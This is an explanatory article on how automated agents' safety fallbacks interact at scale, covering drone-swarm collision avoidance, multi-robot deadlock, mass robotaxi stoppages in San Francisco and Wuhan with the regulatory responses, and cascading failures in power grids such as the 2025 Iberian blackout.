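Messages usually took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to arrive. In the first round of flights, calculating the box took up to 16 milliseconds, three times the limit, because the program started another recalculation whenever any time was left. Phillips and colleagues fixed this by having the program predict how long the next recalculation would take.

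The researchers estimate that the onboard computer could keep up with a swarm of almost 4,000 drones. (With the slower overlap checks from the second round, the same formula gives about 630.) The radios would become overloaded long before that. With only eight drones in the air, each one received about 60% of the messages it should have. For larger swarms, they suggest giving each drone its own time slot for broadcasting.

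Hovering is a compatible fallback if both drones do it. But if only one drone's message arrives, one drone stops and the other keeps flying towards it.

The drones therefore need several chances to communicate before a collision. If each message has a 40% chance of getting lost, the chance of losing five in a row is about 1%. A box covers four seconds, and if messages take half a second to arrive, 3.5 seconds remain. Five messages fit into that time if the drones send them at most 0.875 seconds apart, and they sent one every half second. (The paper's formula gives a limit of 1.125 seconds because it adds the delay where its own definitions require subtracting it.)

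This 99% chance of detection is probably optimistic. At the longest delay, 2.8 seconds, there is time for only three messages, and the chance of losing all three is about 6%. The calculation also treats each loss as independent, although interference that blocks one message may well block the next. If only the fifth message gets through, the drone may not have time to brake.

To test the system, the researchers had the drones spread out over 7,800 m² and follow a target on the ground. The ground station then ordered all of them to the same latitude, longitude and altitude, imitating a faulty command. The drones detected all 140 attempts to make them collide, an average of 3.2 seconds in advance, and never collided. At its top speed of 10 m/s, a drone travels 32 m in 3.2 seconds, and it can stop within that distance by braking at a gentle 1.6 m/s².

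The paper also gives 140 as the total number of flights by individual drones, so it probably counts each drone's flight as a separate attempt. Only six flights involved all eight drones. If each of those counts as one trial, six successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 40%. The drones waited in the air until the ground station released them to resume their original mission, so they did not have to resolve the conflict themselves.

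### When drones fail without warning

A drone that crashes usually can't report it, so the rest of the swarm has to infer the failure from its silence. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (Horaira, 2026) simulated swarms that form a picture in the air, as in a light show, without a central planner. Most of the simulations used 34 drones.

Each drone claims one place in the picture and keeps renewing the claim by radio. If it stops renewing, the claim loses half its strength every 18 time steps. After about 79 steps, the claim is down to 5% of its original strength, and other drones can treat the place as free. For a drone that makes ten decisions a second, this would take about eight seconds.

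If claims faded faster, the swarm would repair the picture sooner but would more often mistake a working drone with a bad radio link for a dead one. After half the swarm disappeared, the survivors restored 90% of the most important places within 400 steps in 96% of runs. The median time was 186 steps, compared with 27 for a central planner that learned of the losses immediately.

Horaira also tested a method in which claims never fade. In the hardest setting, where half of all messages were lost, this method formed the picture in only 5% of runs, compared with 98% for Horaira's controller. But when 80% of messages were lost and the radio range was very short, it succeeded in 97% of runs and Horaira's controller in 77%, presumably because so few messages arrived that a drone's silence was weak evidence that it had failed.

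In these simulations, a separate filter handles collision avoidance without messages, using only the positions of nearby drones, which each drone senses directly. The filter draws a line midway between the drone and each neighbour, and the drone must stay on its own side, at a distance of at least its radius plus a margin for random movement. These lines resemble the planes between braking plans in the previous section, but they lie between the drones' current positions because the simulated drones can stop instantly.

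If a drone disappears, its neighbours have one fewer line to respect. Horaira proves that no two drones collide, regardless of which drones fail or join, as long as new drones appear far enough from the others and every drone can always reach a permitted position. A drone can therefore be wrong about which others are still working without causing a collision.

Horaira ran 720 simulations with the filter, using four ways of assigning places and three levels of random movement, and repeated them without it. Collisions occurred in every run without the filter and in none with it. The filter made the swarm 14–23% slower to form the picture. Without it, the drones had no reliable way of staying apart, so the comparison does not show how this filter would perform against another.

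Combining all the experiments gives a larger sample. Every row of this table used the same filter and differed only in the method of assigning places. A distance of 2 means two drones are just touching.

| How the drones got their places | Runs with an overlap | Smallest distance between two drones |
|---|---|---|
| Horaira's controller | 5 of 21,088 (0.02%) | 1.99 |
| A similar method with fading claims, also tuned | 7 of 12,004 (0.06%) | 1.97 |
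| Central planner | 2 of 4,742 (0.04%) | 1.96 |
| Claims that never fade | 46 of 4,262 (1.1%) | 1.66 |
| Horaira's controller with parts removed or changed | 130 of 8,712 (1.5%) | 1.75 |

The rates are not strictly comparable because the methods did not all go through the same mix of experiments. Horaira attributes the higher rates to jams that form with some methods, when many drones wait near the same blocked or contested place and the filter may have no permitted position available. Unlike in the Simplex architecture, the main controller here can undermine the protection by crowding the drones so tightly that the filter's guarantee no longer applies.

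All five overlaps under Horaira's controller happened when drones had no permitted position left. Four were in jams of 150 or 300 drones, and the fifth was in a swarm of 34 with four times the usual random movement. Each lasted one or two time steps, and the drones overlapped by less than 1% of their diameter. The overall rate of about one overlap in 4,200 runs probably understates the risk in large swarms, because most of the 21,088 runs had only 34 drones.

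### The least-violating move

When there is no permitted position, the filter compares three moves: staying still, going to the last position its search reached, and stepping away from the neighbours. For each move, it finds the line that the drone would violate the most, then picks the move for which that violation is smallest. ACAS X uses the same kind of max-min rule against several aircraft.

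Suppose each drone has a radius of 1 and has to stay 1.14 from every line, which is its radius plus 0.14 for random movement. Three drones in a row have drifted until neighbouring centres are 2.1 apart. The lines on either side of the middle drone are 1.05 away, which is 0.09 too close. If it moved 0.09 to the left, it would be far enough from the line on its right but 0.18 too close to the one on its left, so the least-violating move is to stay still.

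If the outer drones have room, each backs away by 0.09, and the gaps grow to 2.19. Random movement can then bring two neighbours closer by at most 0.28, to 1.91, so they could overlap slightly. Both drones would have to move towards each other by nearly the maximum amount in the same time step, which is probably why the overlaps were so rare and so shallow. In a larger jam, the outer drones may have neighbours behind them that prevent them from backing away.

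The simulated drones move in two dimensions, sense each other's positions exactly and vanish as soon as they are destroyed. A real drone that loses power may fall onto others below it. One that keeps flying but no longer responds to its filter may cross the dividing line between itself and a neighbour, violating the proof's assumption that both drones stay on their own sides. Horaira lists three-dimensional models, flights on real drones and a filter that is provably safe in jams as the next steps.

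### Why robots stop short of their goals

A swarm can avoid every collision and still never finish its task. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) analyses deadlock in robots that use control barrier functions. Each robot's normal controller drives it straight towards its goal, at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. The safety filter then selects the permitted velocity closest to this one.

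Suppose two robots approach each other head-on, each with a goal beyond the other, and must stay at least 1 m apart. The barrier condition limits how fast each robot may move toward the other. With one choice of settings, the limit is 1.5 m/s when they are 2 m apart, 0.83 m/s at 1.5 m, 0.19 m/s at 1.1 m and zero at 1 m, so the robots slow down and stop facing each other.

Either robot could get past by moving sideways, and the barrier condition would allow it. But the desired velocity points straight ahead, as does the permitted velocity closest to it, so the filter adds no sideways movement.

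Grover and colleagues show that a robot in deadlock is in the same position as an object held still by balanced forces:

$$k_i\,(g_i - p_i) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \mu_{ij}\,(p_i - p_j) \;=\; 0.$$

The first term is the pull from the robot's position $p_i$ towards its goal $g_i$, and $k_i$ is the strength of that pull. The second term is the combined push from neighbours at exactly the minimum distance. Each $\mu_{ij}$ acts like the stiffness of a spring between two robots and is zero for neighbours further away.

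The equation shows why strengthening one robot's pull toward its goal isn't enough to break a deadlock. If $k_i$ doubles, $\mu_{ij}$ doubles as well, and the forces still balance. Grover and colleagues prove that two robots always deadlock when they are lined up with their goals and each robot's goal is beyond the other robot, however much their controllers differ in strength.

Two robots deadlock only when they are exactly aligned. In tests with real wheeled robots, sensor noise made this alignment hard to achieve, so the robots were started in the deadlocked position. Three real robots that started at the corners of a triangle, each with a goal on the opposite side, deadlocked until a person intervened.

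Larger groups can get stuck in many more arrangements. Three robots can get stuck in 4 arrangements and four robots in 18, counting each assignment of robots to positions separately. For $N$ robots, Grover and colleagues give a lower bound of $(N+1)(N-1)!/2$, which is about two million for ten robots. Designing a separate escape for each arrangement is therefore impractical.

### Ways out of a deadlock

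One way to break a deadlock is to give a stalled robot a small push. In Horaira's simulations, a drone that has been stuck for more than six time steps adds a sideways movement for the next 14. *FORMULA* (2026), a controller for robots moving in formation, temporarily shifts a robot's target position when safety constraints dominate and the robot has almost stopped. Grover and colleagues warn that small pushes are not guaranteed to work. The controller that caused the deadlock takes over again afterwards and may cause another, and a push can also violate the safety distance.

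In Grover and colleagues' own solution, robots that detect a deadlock circle around each other at exactly the minimum distance until they have swapped sides, then continue to their goals. The researchers prove that two robots will not deadlock again afterwards, and they extend the argument to three. Simulations and experiments with real robots support this. The robots must all recognise the deadlock and rotate in the same direction, and the three-robot version applies only when all three are at the minimum distance from one another.

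*Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that turns robots before they get stuck. Each robot calculates a risk score from how close its neighbours are and how fast they are approaching. As the score rises, the controller gradually rotates the robot's pull toward its goal so that it no longer lines up with the push from a neighbour. An earlier method applied this correction all the time, which made robots take detours even when no neighbours were near.

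Zhang and colleagues simulated four robots swapping places. A standard controller left the robots stuck in the middle. The earlier method and the new one both got them to their goals, and the new one was faster. The team also simulated groups of up to 12 robots and had four real ones swap places around a fifth parked in the centre.

The proof assumes that the robots do not start exactly in line and that each has the positions and velocities of all the others. In the physical test, a motion-capture system supplied the positions. The proof also considers only the balance between a robot's goal and one neighbour, but in a crowd several neighbours can together hold a robot in place. The evidence for crowds therefore comes mainly from the simulations, and even 12 robots is far fewer than the 150 or 300 drones in Horaira's jams.

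Robots can also follow a traffic rule, such as always passing on the right. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey of navigation in tight spaces such as doorways, reports that the right-hand rule resolves deadlocks but can treat robots unfairly and lengthen their routes. Such rules also depend on the chosen side being free. *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a simulation in which two robots following a left-hand rule kept trying to move left while a moving obstacle drove them back, and they never reached their goals.

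Another asymmetry makes some robots yield more than others. Wang and colleagues found in 2016 that two robots stay safe even if one is allowed to use up its safety margin faster than the other. The one with the looser limit drives straight, and the other goes around it. They compare this to giving an ambulance priority in traffic. But if the robots are exactly in line, unequal limits alone would probably not help them pass, because nothing makes either robot move sideways.

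Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, use a table of numbers, called a yielding matrix, to set how robots give way to one another. They prove that deadlock cannot occur if the matrix and the robots' normal controllers meet certain conditions. They simulated different yielding preferences and robot failures. The method lets robots violate the barrier condition by a limited amount and compensates with a larger safety margin. Tuning cannot remove the part of this violation that comes from the robots' limited braking.

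Two robots whose paths cross can also avoid a standstill if one goes first. Suppose each is one metre long and both are the same distance from the crossing point. To clear that point before the second robot arrives, the first has to travel that distance plus its own length. It needs to be only 10% faster than the second if they are 10 m from the crossing point, but twice as fast if they are 1 m from it.

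*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) uses this last-moment factor of two. When the relative motion of two robots is bringing them almost directly towards each other, the method changes their speeds but not their paths. It assumes that their speeds already differ slightly. The robots also take turns updating their commands, which is another small asymmetry.

Chen and Chandra simulated two quadcopters at a narrow doorway and at an intersection, with 50 runs of each. Both drones reached their goals in every run. At the doorway, the second drone slowed to less than a third of the first one's speed.

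These results are weaker evidence than 100 successes might suggest. Every method in the comparison either succeeded in all 50 runs of a scenario or failed in all 50, so the runs were probably very similar. With the speed adjustment switched off, the drones collided in every run instead of deadlocking, so the tests do not isolate the adjustment's effect on deadlock.

The rule also becomes harder to follow as the group grows. It requires one robot in every pair to be at least twice as fast as the other, so with five robots in the same conflict, the fastest would have to travel at least 16 times as fast as the slowest.

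## What happens when a whole fleet of driverless cars stops?

A driverless taxi that stops in a traffic lane can hold up buses, ambulances and fire engines, whereas robots that deadlock in a laboratory hold up only one another. One company may run hundreds of these taxis in a city. Large numbers got stuck in San Francisco in December 2025, in Wuhan in March 2026, and in San Francisco again in July 2026.

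### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot or should not continue its trip, it falls back to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that sorts driving automation into levels. Companies present their robotaxis as level 4, which means the car can reach this condition without a human driver. Preferably the car pulls over, but if it can't, it may stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

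Cars also stop for less serious reasons. When the software is unsure how to proceed, the car may wait while a remote assistant answers a question about the situation. It is debatable whether waiting in a live traffic lane is good enough. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that pauses where a human driver would not is arguably only level 3, the level at which a person must be ready to take over. Smith has pushed for four years to have the standard set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

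For one car, stopping is a sensible fallback. A stationary car is unlikely to hurt anyone, other drivers can usually go around it, an assistant normally answers quickly, and a crew can collect it if necessary. But this depends on a clear lane and an available assistant and crew, which the car shares with others. Hundreds of cars can use up these resources, and are likely to need them at the same moment because they run the same software and face the same blackout or storm.

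### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The robotaxi company Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, though, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it was safe to go and waited at the intersection for the answer.

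Waymo (2026) reported to its state regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the cars in the remaining stops, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

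The cars stopped more than 1,500 times, counting repeated stops by the same car. Some accounts mistakenly give this as the number of stalled cars. Waymo also says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The city's side of the story is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also cover the fire, police and emergency departments. Together, the two filings give this timeline:

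| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope well |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, but a disabled Waymo car blocks its way and it arrives 40 minutes late |
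| 5:32 pm | Fire crews set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking Grant Avenue; ten minutes later, one is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about driverless cars than at any other time that day |

The reports peaked after the suspension, presumably because the cars still had to get off gridlocked streets. Waymo told the cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves. It resumed service the next day except where the power was still out. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's staff told a city hearing in March that they had not cancelled trips at once because their protocol was to get riders to their destinations. PG&E's forecasts of when power would return had also been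 too optimistic.

The people who could remove the cars were overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called five times and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

The total harm the cars caused is uncertain. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport vehicles. SFMTA considers the count too low because staff had more urgent things to do than paperwork. It also says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% higher than on an average day, and most were unrelated to driverless cars.

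Soon after the blackout, Smith suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connections, the software might have rejected the assistants' suggestions, or Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo has since confirmed that requests came in faster than it could answer them. It has not shown publicly whether managing the queue better would have been enough. At the hearing, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but declined to say how this compared with the number of cars in service. Even if all 70 had been on duty with no other city to serve, each would have had to cover up to 12 of the 829 cars.

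### How a backlog feeds itself

As an invented example of how an overload develops, suppose a company runs 800 cars, and each needs one minute of help every two hours. On average, about seven assistants are busy, so a staff of 20 seems more than enough. Then a power outage causes 200 cars to request help at once. The staff can answer 20 requests a minute, so the last car waits ten minutes.

During those ten minutes, the stopped cars block others, including other robotaxis that then need help themselves. Suppose each waiting car causes one new request every ten minutes, on average. The time needed to clear the backlog then depends heavily on its starting size:

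| Cars waiting at the start | Time to clear without new requests | Time to clear with new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 minutes | About 7 minutes |
| 150 | 7.5 minutes | About 14 minutes |
| 190 | 9.5 minutes | About 30 minutes |
| 200 | 10 minutes | Never: 20 new requests a minute replace the 20 answered |
| 250 | 12.5 minutes | Never: the backlog grows |

The staff that handles 150 stopped cars without much trouble cannot recover from 250, so a company that waits to see whether a backlog will clear may wait too long. Such a backlog is a small cascade, like the chains of automatic protection in the next section.

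The order in which assistants answer also matters. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and pointed out that particular cars might have to move first. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), the president of the city's firefighters' union said that if the first car in a line can't determine what to do, the others behind it "turn into paperweights". An assistant who frees the first car in a line of ten may get all ten moving, whereas freeing a car on an empty side street helps only that car.

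Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send to human assistants. It had introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there don't need to contact an assistant at a dark signal. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo told the hearing that it had also created a triage system and given its hotline staff more training. The drawback of marking regions as blacked out is that cars now cross some intersections without the check a person would previously have made.

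### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 pm, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had stopped in the road. Police said at least 100 had stopped, according to Firstpost. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the service had over 1,000 cars in the city as of late 2024. If the fleet was still that size, up to about a tenth of it stopped.

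The cars stopped where they were instead of pulling over. *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) describes some standing in the middle lane of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides. Other drivers rear-ended some of them, but police reported no injuries. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into fast traffic. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) reports that one passenger spent about 90 minutes on an overpass among dump trucks while customer service repeatedly promised a specialist, then cancelled the rescue request. Passengers also said that the app still showed their trips as normal, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). Traffic police and company staff eventually went to the cars and helped people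 leave.

The only official explanation was a preliminary one from the police, who blamed a "system failure". EVMagz reports that customer service staff blamed network problems. Outside experts suspected that the cars had lost contact with the people or computers supporting them, and others blamed a central management system. None of these explanations is established, and Apollo Go had issued no formal response by 3 April, according to *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026).

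The remedy depends on why the cars stopped. Waymo's cars stopped one after another and waited in a queue for help, so more assistants would have helped. If the cars in Wuhan lost their connection, assistants could not have reached them, and each car would have needed a way to leave the traffic lane using only its own sensors and software.

Baidu halted its service in Wuhan during the investigation. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new robotaxi licences, so no company could add cars, enter another city or start new tests. It also told local governments to check their safety rules, according to ArenaEV's *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis*. The freeze limits how many cars can fail together but doesn't change where existing cars stop when they fail.

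### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

On the Fourth of July, crowds came to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Heavy traffic and unplanned road closures then trapped Waymo cars along with everyone else. KQED reports that more than 30 Waymo cars were stuck in the show's only parking area. Dozens stalled across the whole area, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026). Videos showed at least a dozen in a single line.

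Several of the stopped cars ran out of charge, and crews had to tow them. A stopped electric car still uses power for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, so stopping is a stable state only while the battery lasts. After that, nobody can move the car remotely, and a tow truck has to get through the same jam. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo staff and local authorities, chiefly the fire department, took several hours to clear the cars.

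In a letter to the state, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that driverless cars had stopped in travel lanes, blocked key streets and brought traffic to a standstill, trapping shuttle buses. Gazetteer SF called the cars a key reason for the jam in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge. But a large crowd was trying to leave at the same time, and the city's transport agency blamed its bus delays on the crowd's size. The cars made the jam worse, but nobody has published an estimate of how much shorter it would have been without them.

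Waymo said it was reviewing the event, and later pointed to other big events it had served successfully, including World Cup matches. It announced no specific fix in these reports. The instructions about dark signals that it added after the blackout would probably have done little here, since the cars were short of road space and battery charge.

### Withdrawing the fleet before a storm

Waymo had been tracking a storm for hours when it reached the Bay Area on 18 November 2026. The company reduced the number of cars on the road, then paused the whole service at about 11 am, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Some cars still got stuck. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) lists two, one at a flooded intersection on Oak Street and one on Bayshore Boulevard. Campbell's *Waymo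 pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) refers to several that caused traffic jams.

Five days later, Waymo acted even earlier, announcing on a Sunday that it would stop service at 4 am on Monday because of forecast storms and unusually high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). City officials had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the pause had no fixed end date.

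Cars that leave early can use roads that are still open, and each car that remains has more assistants available. In the invented example, the backlog never clears with 200 stranded cars but clears in seven minutes with 100. Withdrawing in stages also keeps the cars from all arriving at the depots at once.

The November figures are only roughly comparable with December's 1,593 stops, though they look far better. The December count comes from Waymo's own logs and includes every qualifying stop of two minutes, while the November count comes from press reports. Flooding and blackouts also affect different numbers of intersections.

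Withdrawing cars early also requires a warning. In May 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and was stuck there for about an hour. Waymo said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any alert, according to Quartz (2026). Earthquakes give almost no warning. If many residents come to depend on robotaxis, withdrawing the cars before a disaster will leave some of them without transport when they need to get away. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency plans that account for this dependence.

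### The case for stopping

Waymo argues that its cars wait at dark intersections because entering one wrongly would be more dangerous. Waiting delays people, but pulling out in front of a truck may kill someone. Waymo's representative also told the March hearing that in San Francisco its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do. On this view, the safety benefits of cautious driving justify a rare traffic jam.

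Moving out of the way can also be dangerous. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. It was trying to pull over, and a rule that always required a car to clear the lane would have led to the same mistake.

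Critics mostly accept that a car should stop when its software is unsure. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, says many systems are designed to do this (*California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Mexico Business News). But when Waymo robotaxis stalled after a San Francisco power outage in December, he called it an "operational management failure" and argued in Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. After an earthquake, thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads that rescuers need.

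This criticism seems right. Weighing a delay against a crash makes sense for one car at one intersection, but it leaves out the patient whose ambulance is stuck behind the car. The more cars a company has on the road, the more harm these stops do to people who never chose to ride in one. The company can still let each car stop when its software is uncertain, as long as it limits how many cars can be stuck at once and has people ready to move them.

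### What regulators now require

The California Legislature's *AB1777* gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and equip every car with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator. New state regulations also require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must report when their cars become immobilised, and remote staff must meet training and qualification standards, as *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

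Emergency officials can also send a geofencing message that marks out an area for driverless cars to leave or avoid. The law gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, though some news reports wrongly say the cars must be gone by then. An earlier draft of the regulations banned driverless cars from operating in the area until officials lifted the order, but the California DMV changed it after commenters objected that the ban went further than the law.

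In a mass stoppage, a car with a flat battery or one boxed in by traffic cannot leave when ordered to. The July jam happened three days after the law's deadline, and prompt orders would not have opened a road for the trapped cars. If an order does work, it sends many cars into the surrounding streets at once, so someone also has to check that those streets have room.

The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, operating area and speed, and the weather in which its cars may drive. In 2023, when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews, the department could only suspend or revoke the permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. In November 2026, the day before the first storm pause, the DMV announced that it had barred Waymo from California's freeways, but not from other roads, after cars entered construction zones and one tried to pass a police traffic block.

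San Francisco also wants the state to require emergency plans, joint exercises to test them, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo had told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking needed to address. After the July jam, Lurie also asked for companies to prove that they can handle major events before they deploy. The city cannot impose any of this itself because the state regulates driverless cars. It has asked for the requirements to increase with fleet size, since a plan that works for 100 cars may fail for 1,000.

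## When does one protective action set off the next?

In a cascade, one agent's fallback creates the conditions that trigger another's. The robotaxis that stopped across San Francisco in December 2025 mostly reacted instead to a shared trigger, the blackout. Detailed records of cascades exist for power grids and stock exchanges because both rely on thousands of automatic protections, each acting within seconds on its own measurements.

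### How far a cascade spreads

Let $R$ be the average number of further fallbacks that one fallback triggers. If $R$ is 0.5, the first fallback triggers half a fallback on average, that leads to another quarter, and so on. The average total, including the first, is

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}.$$

This gives 2 fallbacks at $R = 0.5$, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95, so a small increase in $R$ adds many more fallbacks when $R$ is already close to 1. When $R$ is above 1, each round triggers more fallbacks on average than the last, until the system runs out of agents or something else stops the cascade.

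Statisticians call this model a branching process. Qi, Ju and Sun (2014) apply it to blackouts in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes*. Each outage independently causes a random number of others, and if the average is below 1, the cascade always dies out. If the average is above 1, the cascade may still die out by chance. For example, if the number of further outages follows a Poisson distribution (a common choice for events that are individually unlikely) with an average of 1.5, about 42% of cascades die out. A system may therefore come through two or three triggers unharmed even if its $R$ is above 1.

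For ordinary faults on power lines, $R$ is low. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) calculates 0.28 further line outages per outage, or about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one. Even so, cascading made sequences of more than five outages about ten times as likely.

But $R$ is not constant. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, Dobson (2018) analysed 10,942 line outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. Dobson grouped outages less than a minute apart into one generation and started a new cascade after any gap of more than an hour. In the curve fitted to the data, a first generation leads to a second about 17% of the time, a second to a third 38% of the time, and a third to a fourth 52% of the time. With a constant $R$ of 0.28, that chance would settle at about 28%.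 The simple formula therefore underestimates how often long cascades occur, and those are the ones that cause large blackouts.

One possible reason is that each failed line shifts its load onto the others, as in the model in *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016), so the remaining lines have less spare capacity. Another possible reason is weather, because a storm can bring down several lines separately within an hour, and Dobson's method counts them as one cascade. During storms, 3.7% of cascades had ten or more generations, compared with 0.4% at other times. But the chance of a further generation also rose in the data without storms, so weather is not the whole explanation.

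Cascades can also spread beyond immediate neighbours. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) reports that in over half of cases, the next outage was on a line that did not adjoin the previous one. A monitor that watched only adjacent lines would miss those outages.

An estimate of $R$ can also be too low because it counts only one kind of fallback. Suppose that, on average, each generator that disconnects causes 0.5 more generators and 0.4 factories to disconnect, and each factory that disconnects causes 0.4 generators and 0.5 more factories to do so. Someone who counts only generators would calculate an $R$ of 0.5 and expect two disconnections in total. But each disconnection causes an average of 0.9 others, so the average total is ten. When Qi and colleagues simulated a test grid, their estimate also moved closer to 1 when they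 accounted for how different kinds of outage affect each other.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up an expert panel, which published its final report in March 2026. High voltage drove the collapse, and the panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describes it as the first blackout of this kind on the European system.

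An alternating-current grid carries *reactive power* as well as the power that runs machines. Reactive power flows back and forth between the network and the equipment connected to it. Absorbing it lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long high-voltage lines supply reactive power when they are lightly loaded, so generators and other equipment have to absorb the surplus.

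If the voltage gets too high, an automatic switch called a relay disconnects a generator to protect it. If that generator was absorbing reactive power, disconnecting it raises the voltage at the other generators, and their relays may disconnect them too. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) describes this as a positive feedback loop.

Spain's renewable plants generally absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage, so a plant that reduced its output also did less to hold the voltage down. Power flows had also oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. The grid operators reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage.

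Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) and the panel's briefing give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 pm | Two episodes of oscillation, which operators damp |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
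| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

The three large disconnections totalled 2,010 MW, about 8% of Spain's demand at the time. According to Albustami and Taha, the Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes of reactive power (MVAr), compared with a loss of about 100 MVAr when the renewable plants reduced their output. The second disconnection came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about a second later. Spain had reactors that could absorb more reactive power, but only 58% of their capacity was connected, and staff had to switch on the rest by hand, which was too slow.

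The grid voltage near Granada was 417.9 kV just before the first disconnection, within the normal European limit of 420 kV. A relay may measure the voltage on the far side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the main grid voltage is normal. This probably happened here, since the transformer's own protection acted.

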